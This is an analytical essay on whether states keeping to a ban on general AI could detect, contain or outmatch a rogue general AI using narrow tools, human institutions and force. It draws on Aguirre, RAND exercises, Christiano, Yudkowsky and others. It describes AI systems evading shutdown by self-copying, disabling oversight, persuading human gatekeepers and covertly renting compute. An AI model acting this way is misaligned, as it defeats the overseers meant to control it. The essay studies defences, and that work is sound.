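# Whether compliant states can counter a rogue general AI using only narrow systems

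## The question and the situation it describes

Researchers divide artificial intelligence (AI) into narrow and general systems. A narrow AI is built for one domain, such as finding software flaws or predicting protein structures, and cannot pursue goals outside it. A general AI can plan and act across most cognitive domains, including ones its developers did not build it for. A chess program is narrow. The large language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents are much closer to general AI, and several of the companies that make them want to build systems that match or beat people at nearly every mental task.

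Some critics of that aim want an international agreement that forbids general AI and permits narrow AI. Under this narrow-only regime, a compliant state is one that keeps to the agreement and so has no general AI of its own. The ban would have to be enforced, because a state, company or group might build general AI anyway. Anyone who does so is a defector, and the result is a rogue general AI, whether the defector controls the system or nobody does. Compliant states would have only narrow tools, human institutions and physical force to counter it. It is far from clear that these would be enough, although a world without the ban would have dangerous general systems too.

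### What a ban might look like

Anthony Aguirre set out one plan of this kind in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre is a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. He wants governments to stop developers from building AI that combines high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Only humans had all three when he wrote, and he thinks the combination would let machines replace people wholesale.

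His appendix gives a working test for each property. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars meet this test, but GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, does not. A system has strong generality if it has a wide scope, performs competently on tasks its developers never trained it for, and has a real ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 meets this test, but AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, does not. A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at whatever it does best, which AlphaFold does and GPT-4 does not.

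The rules get stricter the more of these properties a system has. A system that is strong in only one faces no restriction on training. If it is strong in two, the developer must register it and, before release, present a safety case, a structured argument that the risk of major harm stays below an agreed level. A system strong in all three needs government approval before training, and its safety case must include a kill switch that nobody can remove. Its developers would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if nobody proved fault. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could escape that liability.

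The only outright ban in Aguirre's plan is on systems above a certain size, measured by compute, the processing power that goes into training or running an AI system. Engineers count compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Nobody could use more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train a system, or run one faster than 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second, until states agreed to lift the caps. The training cap was higher than the compute used to train any system at the time, and about 50 times the estimate he cites for GPT-4. Developers could not avoid it by training a small model on a large one's output, because the large model's compute would count towards the total.

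The plan still allows narrow systems of any skill, general "oracles" that answer questions but do not act, general systems at about human level, and composites of several parts that people can monitor. On paper, even an autonomous, general, expert-level system could win approval if it stayed under the compute caps. So the plan is looser than a pure narrow-only regime, and its only sharp limit is on compute. Aguirre acknowledges that this limit is weak, because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He thinks a cap would probably not prevent a general AI capable of serious disruption unless governments set it quite low. The rogue system that compliant states have to worry about might therefore be one that never exceeded the cap.

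### How a rogue system could arise

The simplest route is open defection, in which a government leaves or ignores the agreement and builds general AI without hiding it. Aguirre concedes that the record of preventing major powers from developing a technology they strongly want "isn't great". Compliant states would at least know who was building the system and could start to respond before it was finished.

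A defector could instead build general AI in a covert project. Other states might then learn of the system only when its owner used or announced it. Whether inspectors could find the hidden computers in time is a separate dispute.

A covert project could also lose control of what it built. This may be the worst case for early warning, because the people who first notice the escape will have broken an international ban and have a strong reason to conceal it. The possibility has some empirical support. In *Keep the Future Human*'s chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre points to evaluations in which existing AI systems tried to disable oversight, or to avoid shutdown by copying themselves elsewhere. These tests, run under arranged conditions, are evidence that such behaviour occurs, but much weaker evidence that a system could survive for long outside the laboratory.

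The escape differs from the other routes in that the system has no owner, which matters a great deal for defence. A defector who commands a general AI has a capital or a headquarters, a budget, and leaders with something to lose. Other states can threaten those leaders, offer them terms, or bomb the data centre. Aguirre expects that governments would be highly motivated to seize or destroy a rival's system, perhaps starting by sabotaging training runs or attacking chip factories. He considers this a likely path to catastrophic war because several of these governments have nuclear weapons.

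Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, reserves the term "rogue AI" for a system that operates outside human control and in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. Such a system has no owner, so there is no obvious party to threaten. His analysis concerns a system that has spread, or is about to spread, around the world, so bombing any single building would achieve little. He sets aside attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the system, though he thinks they are probably a critical part of any overall strategy. Such attempts would be difficult because nobody would know what the system wanted or whether it was listening.

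Governments might also not know which of these situations they were in. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs of a crisis exercise at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Policy analysts and current and former US officials played the president's senior security advisers. They were told that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that the attacker was still unknown. If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan. But they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks if the attacker was an uncontrolled AI agent, and they could not prepare for both possibilities.

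Four discussions of a script, all from the American side, give some idea of how much officials' decisions would depend on knowing whether the attacker had an owner, but they cannot establish which response would have worked. The players also found measures worth taking whoever was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that a defence able to stop a superintelligent system in the act would work against both an uncontrolled system and an obedient one in the hands of a hostile state. Such a defence would be the most valuable kind to have, though presumably also the hardest to build.

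### Three grades of success

"Countering" a rogue general AI could mean detecting it, containing it or outmatching it, and people who disagree about whether it is possible often have different meanings in mind. Detecting the system means learning that it exists. For example, an intelligence service might discover that a supposed weather-modelling centre is training a general AI. Containing it means stopping it from spreading and acting, as when soldiers cut the centre's power and network links before any copy gets out. Outmatching it means defeating it in open contest. If copies were already running in twenty countries and attacking banks and power grids, the defenders would outmatch the system by keeping the banks and grids working and removing copies faster than new ones appeared.

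That last contest depends largely on the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to stop it. Containment depends more on speed and physical access. A state with ordinary police and no advanced AI could contain a system that runs in one known building without needing to outmatch it.

Success at one grade does not guarantee success at the next. In the second half of the RAND exercise, set a week after the attack, the players received confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. By then the agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The government had detected the agents but failed to contain them. Smith and colleagues report that many players thought an effective response to something so widespread might be nearly impossible. The spread was written into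 the scenario, so it is an illustration, not a forecast. But a real government could easily end up in the same position, with excellent information and no effective way to act on it.

### Where narrow AI ends

People often cannot tell a narrow system from a general one, though the question assumes they can. Many of today's best security tools are general language models set to one task, such as reading source code for flaws. A company takes a model that can also discuss history and plan a holiday, trains it a little further or gives it special instructions, and sells it as a bug finder.

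Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that the most competent systems in any particular domain are now general ones, and that developers usually make domain-specific models by adapting a general model, with some notable exceptions. They also offer a reason why training a narrow model from scratch may be hard. They trained small neural networks on an artificial task, which was to tell whether the number of ones at certain positions in a string of bits is odd or even. The hard version involved 16 positions, and four easy versions involved four positions each. When the training data mixed easy and hard versions, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one, but none of the 40 learned it within two billion examples when the data contained only the hard version. The networks apparently needed the simpler skills as building blocks.

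If security work resembles the puzzle, a developer who trains only on security data will end up with a worse tool, or with none. But it is very uncertain whether it does. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and they note that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad body of text. Results on bit strings cannot show how good a purpose-built bug finder could become.

A general model that is narrowed after training may keep some of the skills it was meant to lose. The same researchers took networks that had learned two families of skills and deleted as many neurons as they could while preserving one family. Often they could still revive part of the other with a little retraining, because the two families shared neurons. The amount of overlap varied between networks, and in at least one case an extra round of training, designed to concentrate the wanted skills in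 fewer neurons, removed the unwanted ones cleanly. A model can therefore be narrowed, at least on a toy problem, but a regulator could not assume that a model sold as narrow had lost its other abilities.

A ban on general AI can define "narrow" in two ways. Under a strict definition, it describes what a system can do, so a general model assigned to find software flaws is still banned, and compliant states must give it up and build replacements from scratch. Under a loose definition, it describes how a system is used, so a general model stays legal if limits on its instructions, its tools and its users restrict it to one task.

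Aguirre's text supports both the strict and the loose reading of "narrow". He defines narrow AI strictly, as a system with a fixed and limited scope that its makers specifically designed and trained it for. But he would permit oracles and human-level general systems, which fit the loose reading much better. His test for autonomy also covers any system that someone could easily make autonomous, and he admits that a very general and capable system may be hard to build any other way. An expert-level bug finder made from a general model, with a lock that someone could remove in an afternoon, could therefore fall in his most restricted tier below the caps.

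The answer depends on how strictly "narrow" is read. Under the strict reading, defenders might face a rogue general AI with tools well behind the best that exist today. Under the loose reading, they would keep something close to today's best tools, and the gap between them and the defector would shrink. But they would also be keeping, within their own borders, systems that would be general AI if their restrictions were removed. Anyone who argues that narrow systems are enough, or that they are hopeless, should say which narrow systems they mean.

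### What compliant states keep

Compliant states keep some assets under either reading. The ban does not affect human experts, and Aguirre relies heavily on them. He sees no need for an artificial nuclear physicist when there are human ones who would benefit from better instruments. Compliant states also keep their laws and courts, which can license developers, order a halt to dangerous work and prosecute those who carry on. They also keep their armed forces, and an air force can destroy a data centre, which is a large building with a conspicuous electricity supply.

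Compliant states would probably also hold most of the world's chips and electricity if the main chip-producing states stay in the agreement. Aguirre notes that one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the relevant chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of them. A small defector would have to rely on stockpiled or smuggled chips or build its own chip industry. The compliant states' advantage would be much smaller if the defector were the United States or China.

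The last asset is time. In *Keep the Future Human*'s chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre proposes that governments use it for large public programmes, including security features built into chips and a national effort to rewrite existing software so that its security can be proved mathematically. He expects this time to be limited because compute caps will become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper. Governments could also easily waste it. The players in the RAND exercise wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised machines, but they told Smith and colleagues that the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities needed to carry one out.

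## The view that narrow systems and human institutions are enough

Some researchers think defenders could build such capabilities, and could do so without a general AI of their own. Nobody makes the whole case in one place. The people who supply its parts were mostly arguing about something else, namely whether a superintelligence (an AI far better than humans at nearly everything) would be certain to win a fight with humanity. Applied to compliant states and put as strongly as possible, the case has four premises:

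1. A defender does not need to outthink the attacker, only to make attacks slow, expensive and easy to notice. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of their work for RAND, describe the goal as "not invulnerability, but deliberate cost imposition on an extremely capable adversary".
2. Some barriers rest on mathematics or physics and hold against any intelligence. Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect that a superintelligence "will still operate within the constraints of computation, information theory, and physics".
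3. Defenders start with nearly all the resources. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects that "the world's aggregate AI capacity will greatly exceed that of any single system".
4. Humans supply the generality that their tools lack. A bug finder cannot work out that a wave of break-ins is a distraction from something worse, but an analyst can, given what Vermeer and Heitzenrater call "breathing room to observe, respond, and adapt".

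If all four are true, compliant states could contain a rogue general AI, or at least keep their societies running while they hunted it down.

The first premise is the most intuitive. A fraudster who is cleverer than everyone at a bank still cannot move fifty million dollars on his own if the transfer needs approval from two officers in different cities. He has to fool both, and either might call the police. The other premises need more support.

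### Who holds the resources

In his report, written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler objects to the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. He instead pictures a large collection of services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part. Some of them develop new services. In this picture, a system that pursued broad goals of its own would be one more product of this development process, and it would arrive in a world that already had superintelligent services.

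Such a system would therefore have a lot of competition. Drexler draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counts an ability as a "superpower" only if its owner substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Drexler contrasts this with a "supercapability", which is merely enormous by today's standards. A rogue system that could find every flaw in every bank's software would have a supercapability, but it would gain very little if the banks' own tools had found and fixed the same flaws a year earlier.

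This is a good argument, but it only partly applies to a narrow-only regime. The defenders in Drexler's scenario have superintelligent services, and he presents the whole collection as a form of general intelligence. A service that can develop new services in any domain would probably be illegal under the strict reading of "narrow", and perhaps under the loose one. His confidence in the defenders' combined capacity also comes from how AI research works now, with many groups training similar systems for many purposes. A ban would end much of that work, so compliant states would still have most of the chips, factories and people, but the defector might have the only system of its kind.

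Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum and has written about defensive technology, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours when such a lead becomes dangerous. If every AI improves exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same. If improvement is faster than exponential, a small lead grows. In his worst case, someone suddenly discovers something, such as a way to multiply compute by a hundred, and uses it to find all the other improvements before anyone else can.

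Compliant states would have a problem even in the mildest of these cases, because the ratio holds only if both sides keep improving. A defector that starts out twice as capable and doubles its capability every year will be 64 times as capable after five years if the defenders don't improve. The defenders' narrow tools would improve too, and a defector short of chips might not manage to double its capability. But the law would forbid compliant states from building equally general systems, so they would need to have done a great deal of work beforehand.

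### Preparing the ground

Drexler's own argument relies on early preparation. He imagines teams of AI services inventing attacks and defences in simulation before any hostile agent exists. The simulations would give the attacker better technology than it is likely to have, and the defender an advantage in quantity. Governments would then deploy the defences that won by a wide margin. They would also monitor physical capabilities, estimating the most that an untrustworthy group could do with its equipment, and step in before that became a threat. A government could notice that a rogue system had acquired a chemical plant without understanding the system's plans. Drexler calls this an abstract sketch and leaves open how governments would agree to it.

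*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) makes a more concrete case for preparation. *AI 2027* is a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 takes control of the world and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the AI gains nearly godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly change. He thinks air filtration, better vaccines and verified software could make the AI's victory much less certain.

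He also sets out three conditions necessary for such defences to work on a large scale. First, local authorities, which could be human or AI, must run physical security, and the hostile AI must not control them all. Second, the hostile AI must be unable to hack every country's or city's defences at once. Third, it must not dominate the flow of information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. Compliant states could meet the first condition fairly easily if they started early, since it depends on how they organise their police and armed forces, but the other two depend on how capable the hostile AI is.

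Buterin argues that defenders do not need a clean victory, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a strong reason not to attack if the attack has a high probability of at least partly failing. This is plausible for a system with a lot to lose, and for a government that commands one. It is less plausible for an escaped system that people will delete as soon as they find it, because waiting would not make it safer.

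Buterin's general advice is to put more effort into protecting potential targets and less into hunting down threats. Hunting down every threat would take universal surveillance by a dominant power, and a capable AI might subvert the surveillance system and use it for offence. A narrow-only regime relies largely on inspectors looking for hidden projects, so on Buterin's view it would also need strong defences. He supports slowing down the most advanced AI, preferably through a treaty on hardware, but warns that the treaty may increase the risk if military-adjacent actors win an exemption.

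Kokotajlo (2025), a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, objects in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armour would not be feasible. He accepts that a rival company with a friendly AI could block any particular attack, but he thinks a rival six months behind would probably lose. Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, doubts this. He argues that an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover, so defenders could still stop it if they were six months late.

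Davidson's point is encouraging for compliant states, but it depends on their lag being short. A state that has given up general AI might be several years behind a successful defector, and the time it takes to build factories would then give it little protection.

Another objection from the same discussion matters less under a ban. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, notes that in *AI 2027* all the defensive technology would come from AIs allied with the attacker, which could withhold it or produce poor versions. Compliant states would build their defences without the rogue system's help, though their tools might be worse than the attacker's.

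### Barriers that do not depend on intelligence

Vermeer and Heitzenrater try to show that worse tools could be good enough. They borrow the method of security engineers, who divide a defence into four components. Primitives are the basic building blocks, which rest on mathematics or physics. Protocols are rules for how primitives interact. Practices add real-world constraints that keep the protocols usable. A threat model describes exactly what the attacker can do.

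In online banking, for example, an encryption algorithm is a primitive, and the exchange of messages in which a browser and a bank agree on a key is a protocol. Keeping the bank's most important keys in a safe might be a practice. The threat model might assume that the attacker has access to every message on the network but can't get into the building. An engineer who calls the system secure means secure against that attacker. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to treat superintelligence as an additional, extremely demanding threat model, so that people can argue about its specific abilities instead of assuming it is omnipotent.

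The search for primitives covers three fields: computational complexity, information theory and the manipulation of the physical world. Some of the limits in these fields are firmer than others. Most everyday encryption is safe because nobody knows a fast way to break it, but nobody has proved that no fast way exists, and a superintelligence might find one. The limits in information theory are proven. The laws of physics are very well tested, but a defence that relies on them can still fail if an attacker finds a route the defender overlooked.

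In their worked case, two people, Alice and Bob, want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to intercept. At first AIvan can discover stored keys, and by the end it can invent new physics. Alice and Bob add protections as its assumed powers grow. They move their keys offline, use Faraday shielding to block electromagnetic signals, and adopt post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad made from true randomness.

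A one-time pad is a secret random key as long as the message. Suppose Alice wants to send ATTACK, and she and Bob share the key XMCKLR. She turns each letter into a number (A is 0, B is 1 and so on), adds the number for the matching letter of the key, and starts again from A whenever she passes Z. The result is XFVKNB. Bob subtracts the key and reads ATTACK.

AIvan sees XFVKNB and can easily use a computer to try all 26<sup>6</sup> possible keys, or about 309 million. But it learns nothing about the message from the search. The key UBQGAY turns the same letters into DEFEND, every other six-letter string also has exactly one key that produces it, and all the keys are equally likely. If AIvan thought beforehand that ATTACK had a 70% chance and DEFEND 30%, it must still think so afterwards. In symbols, P(message | ciphertext) = P(message), where the ciphertext is the scrambled text. More intelligence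 cannot help, because the ciphertext alone contains no information about the message except its length.

The proof holds only if the key is truly random, at least as long as the message, secret, and never reused. People break these rules. In the 1940s the makers of Soviet one-time pads duplicated some pages, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic.

Even a perfect one-time pad protects very little. Alice has to write the message before she encrypts it, so malicious software on her computer can read it there. AIvan can bribe Bob or cut the cable. If it correctly guesses that XFVKNB means ATTACK, it can also change the letters to AQHOYU, which Bob will decrypt as DEFEND. Alice and Bob can guard against this by using more shared random key to authenticate the message, but they first have to get all of that key to each other safely.

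A society under attack most needs availability, meaning that its electricity, water and hospitals keep working. A rogue AI could destroy a power station without reading anyone's mail. Codes are useful for stopping it from forging commands to the station, but they cannot stop a drone from attacking it. The AIvan case proves much less than compliant states would need, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater do not claim otherwise. They call their view a hypothesis that researchers still have to formalise and test.

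### People as the way in

Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat humans as a side channel, the security term for a route that bypasses a protocol. An AI that cannot break a code might talk someone into handing over the key. But they argue that persuasion is never assured and that every attempt risks exposure. Defenders can also require several people to authorise an action, or divide a secret among them. One scheme splits a key among five people so that any three can restore it, but any two learn nothing about it.

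Suppose, as an invented example, that a rogue AI has a one-in-five chance of persuading any given officer, and a site opens only if four officers agree. If the chances are independent, the AI succeeds once in 625 attempts. That looks very safe for a single site, but if the AI tries a thousand such sites once each, the chance that at least one opens is about 80%. The AI would have had to approach a great many officers by then, and some would surely have reported it, so the defenders would probably know they were under attack.

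The weak point is the assumption of independence, because an argument or threat that works on one officer may well work on colleagues with the same training and fears. The best-known evidence about persuasion is also discouraging. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, ran informal experiments in which he played a confined AI and tried to convince a human gatekeeper to release him. He often succeeded, but the evidence is thin because there were few runs and he did not publish the transcripts.

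Buterin proposes giving people their own AI assistants, which would run locally, be loyal to their users and point out manipulation. A Taiwanese app already does something like this for scams and rumours. Since universal adoption would be slow, he suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and other direct decision makers. But he imagines an assistant only slightly less capable than the manipulator. A narrow scam detector would be far less capable, and might do little against a manipulator that invented new methods.

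### Whether the hardening could happen in time

Otto Barten makes the most direct criticism of the RAND proposal in his post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*. He likes the human chains and does not think anyone can rule out the approach as a whole. But he considers many of the proposed safeguards inadequate because human attackers have already beaten them. RAND's list includes air gaps, which separate a computer from every outside network. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, crossed one. Barten adds that Faraday cages and cryptography fail if somebody manipulates the people who use them.

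Barten also thinks defenders would have to protect far more than a secret message. If an AI tried to frighten humanity into submission by killing one per cent of it, they would have to secure nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, food and water supplies, nuclear power plants and self-driving cars, among much else. He doubts that layers of trustworthy people could surround all of these. The repeated security reviews that RAND wants could take years, which is too long if AI improves quickly. Cryptography would be useless against a weapon based on science that nobody had discovered yet.

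Vermeer and Heitzenrater would answer that a barrier can fail and still be worth having, because it slows the attacker and makes detection more likely. Stuxnet supports both sides. The air gap made the operation much harder than an ordinary hack, and researchers did find the software, but only in 2010, after it had done its damage.

Buying time also helps only if the defenders can use it. Barriers that delay a rogue AI by a week are useful if the authorities find its data centre and cut the power in that time, but the delay may help the AI if it spends the week copying itself to machines in other countries. The argument therefore depends on an incident-response plan, and governments have no common framework for analysing and responding to a loss of control, according to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*.

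It is also unclear whether anyone would prepare these defences in advance. Yudkowsky, replying under Kokotajlo's post, asks why nobody built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He argues that societies do not usually prepare like this, and that even Covid-19 did not lead to massive investment in fast defences. Barten similarly worries that too few decision makers take the danger seriously.

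A narrow-only regime might do better on this score, since governments that had agreed to ban general AI would already have accepted that it was dangerous. But they might equally decide that the ban had solved the problem. Hardening does not require a ban. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States invest in resilience without restricting AI progress or trying to win the race.

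Defenders would have to finish most of the hardening before a system escaped. Vermeer, who co-wrote the more optimistic paper, concluded in a separate analysis that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world.

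## The view that only general AI can stop general AI

Vermeer was judging tools that already exist. Other researchers think that even much better narrow tools would not be enough, and that defenders will need a system at least as capable as the attacker. Their main reason is that a general attacker could combine methods from different domains, invent new ones and act faster than any human committee.

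Suppose a rogue system tries to acquire its own computers. It sends a company a fake invoice, uses the money to rent servers in the name of a real business, and pays an unsuspecting contractor to install more machines in a warehouse. The bank's fraud detector registers one slightly odd payment, the hosting firm sees a new customer, and the contractor sees an ordinary job. Every narrow tool could work well and still miss the plan. A human analyst might connect these events, but perhaps not before the machines were running.

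Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, gives larger examples in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). He imagines armies of AI "trolls" that study people online to sway them, and millions of computer viruses coordinated in ways no human team could devise. He writes that against an enemy smarter than humans, "it seems logical to employ assistance that also surpasses human ...".

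A rogue AI's speed and numbers make the problem worse. Bengio points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that a single trained system could run as hundreds of thousands of copies that never rest. A committee that met once a day to direct the defence would fall far behind within a day.

### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, is much more optimistic about the contest. In January 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, TIME asked him what would happen if someone with an urge to dominate built that goal into an AI. He answered that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and that smarter, good systems would act like police and armies and take down the badly behaved ones. He wants AI to be as open as possible, so that progress is fast and people with bad intentions always trail behind.

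The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if everyone could download powerful AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own extremely powerful weapons although the police have a legal monopoly. This shows at most that a society can survive with a lot of weapons in private hands. The comparison with the police also gives some support to the view that compliant states could manage with narrow systems. Police usually win because there are more of them, they can call for help, and most of the public is on their side, not because they are cleverer than criminals. Compliant states would have all these advantages without a general AI.

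LeCun also assumes that the good AI will be obedient because people will set its goals. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that LeCun's proposed design for a controllable AI could work only if somebody solves a hard technical problem with its "intrinsic cost" module, roughly the part that determines what the system treats as good or bad. If nobody solves it, there may be no good AI to use against a rogue one.

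Bengio adds that an AI may behave badly even if its owner has good intentions. He also doubts that a majority of good systems would necessarily beat a few rogue ones, since the rogue systems could choose the form of attack that most favours the attacker. A lethal first strike might succeed before the majority could respond.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a more guarded proposal in 2022, under the name "defensive deployment". Careful developers would hold a system back until they were confident it was safe, then deploy it quickly to reduce the opportunities open to dangerous systems from less careful developers. For example, the safe system might find and repair software flaws before anyone could exploit them. Karnofsky's proposal is more plausible than LeCun's because it requires developers to establish safety first. But it needs a safe general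 system to be running before the dangerous one attacks, and a narrow-only regime would prohibit such a system unless it made an exception.

### Copying the attacker's strategy

Neither LeCun nor Karnofsky explains exactly why a good AI should do as well as a bad one. Christiano (2019) gives a reason in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Paul Christiano researches AI alignment, the study of how to make an AI's goals match those of the people it is meant to serve. He asks who will control the long-run future, a broader question than who would win a single conflict, but much of his reasoning applies to both.

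The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could place a stone anywhere, then follow that strategy as if moving second. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

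Christiano applies a similar idea to AI, and his argument goes like this:

1. An unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99%.
2. Divide the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI.
3. Whatever the AI does to gain influence, each group can do something analogous and gain about as much. This is the strategy-stealing assumption.
4. If the AI expects a share *v* of all future influence, each human group can therefore expect *v* as well. The shares must add up to one, so 100*v* = 1 and *v* = 1%. Humans end up with 99%, just as they started.

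The fourth step comes from the researcher Jessica Taylor, whose work on coalitions Christiano cites. The argument depends mostly on the third step. In Christiano's example, an aligned AI can copy an unaligned AI's strategy exactly, except that the profits go into a different bank account. He doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to use while looking for ways it could fail.

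He lists eleven such ways. The most important is that people might learn to build smart AI without learning to align it. If every smart AI wanted to fill the universe with paper clips, building one would help only people who wanted paper clips.

Christiano does not discuss a ban on general AI, but a ban would make the third step fail in much the same way. Suppose the rogue system runs a hundred thousand copies of itself as scientists and uses whatever they invent. Even with 99 times as many chips, a compliant state could not copy this strategy, because it would have no general system to run on them.

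The compliant states' extra chips would still help. As a crude illustration, suppose each side's influence is proportional to its resources multiplied by how effectively it uses them. If the rogue system uses its 1% of the resources ten times as effectively as everyone else uses the rest, its share of influence is 10/(10 + 99), or about 9%. At a hundred times as effective, its share is about half, and at a thousand times it is 91%. Nobody knows which of these numbers is closest. But compliant states could clearly be somewhat less effective than the attacker, perhaps even much less, and still have more influence, as long as they began with nearly all the resources.

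People may also be unable to steal a strategy because it is too complex or subtle for them to understand, as Wei Dai notes in a comment on Christiano's post. This could be a problem for compliant states even if their narrow tools were good enough to carry the strategy out.

Some of Christiano's other failures would hurt defenders even if they had a general AI. Humans need clean air and food, so a rogue system could threaten them with an engineered plague and have little to fear from one itself, although its computers would depend on power stations and other complex infrastructure. A reckless minority could also threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of everything. The majority could not usefully make the same threat, because it would be threatening to destroy what it wanted to keep.

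Christiano ends by arguing that a majority does not always have to copy a minority, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad. A town can shut a dangerous factory without building one of its own. So when strategy-stealing fails, compliant states lose one way of keeping up with a rogue system, but they could still win by cutting off its power or seizing its computers, provided they knew where it was.

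### The weak act that nobody has named

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that stopping everyone else is too hard for any safe AI. He notes that suitable chips are everywhere and that algorithms keep improving. He estimates that about two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He concludes that somebody must carry out what he calls a pivotal act, an action drastic enough to prevent all of them from building a dangerous system.

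Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act is an AI that builds tiny machines to burn every GPU, the kind of chip developers use to train AI. He does not advocate this, but uses it to indicate roughly how much power a real pivotal act would need. A "pivotal weak act" would be one an AI could perform while still too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky says nobody has named one and nobody will, because none exists.

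Part of his argument is only a challenge to name an act, and he treats people's failure to do so as evidence. That evidence is weak unless they looked hard in the right places. He also gives a more general reason. If people could stop every other developer with the abilities they already have, they would not need to wait for an AI. If they can't, they need a system that can do something they could not work out for themselves, and he thinks any system able to do that on the necessary scale would be dangerous.

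The second half of this reasoning has a gap, because a machine can be far better than people in one domain without being a threat to them. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures that no biologist could work out by hand, yet it cannot plan or pursue anything. Yudkowsky could reply that proteins do not resist being studied, whereas rival developers are intelligent people who do not want anyone to stop them. This reply is reasonable and makes it much less likely that a weak act exists, but it does not prove that none does.

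Treaty enforcement is the obvious candidate, since inspectors, chip controls and, as a last resort, air strikes could do much of what the GPU-burning machines would do. A narrow AI might help by searching satellite images for unexplained data centres. Strictly speaking, this doesn't meet the challenge, because people would do most of the work, with the AI assisting. But it would solve the practical problem that made a pivotal act seem necessary.

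Yudkowsky objects that joint restraint only delays the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely worldwide. The disagreement is therefore about how thoroughly and for how long states could enforce a treaty. Yudkowsky has since campaigned for an international halt, so he evidently does not see the lack of a weak act as a reason to give up on a halt.

Enforcement is much less effective once a system has escaped and spread, because removing every copy might take another powerful AI, such as the "hunter/killer" system that RAND has considered, or something nearly as drastic as burning the GPUs.

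### Why good general AI might still lose

Some critics agree that narrow tools are not enough but doubt that general AI would be either. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that good general systems would fail to stop a bad one in many situations, because attack may be easier than defence, the good systems may lack the resources they need, and people may not trust them enough to let them act. In some cases, the only adequate defence would be to prevent the bad system from existing.

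The lack of trust is a particular problem for anyone who wants a general AI for its speed. If it detects an intruder in a hospital network but needs a committee's approval to disconnect the hospital, it is hardly faster than the committee. Letting it act without approval would give a system that people do not fully trust the authority to disconnect hospitals.

Byrnes is also pessimistic about better cybersecurity, global coordination and more resilient societies. The options he considers feasible are all extreme. Governments could forcibly prevent anyone from building general AI, rely on friendly systems that do not submit to human correction, or set up a massive defence after a catastrophe. He thinks they are unlikely to do any of these. Forcible prevention is very close to an enforced ban, so someone who agrees with most of his argument could still support a narrow-only regime.

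Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, identify a different handicap, which is that a defender must obey the law. Otto Barten, who also criticised RAND's plans for hardening, and Sammy Martin distinguish five legal forms that a defensive AI could take:

| Legal form | What the AI could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' systems | It has few powers outside its clients' own servers |
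| Police | Stop systems that break the law | It can act only after an offence, and only on its own state's territory |
| Army | Attack foreign systems | It cannot normally act against its own citizens, and may start a war |
| Security service | Operate secretly at home or abroad | Other states may retaliate if they discover it |
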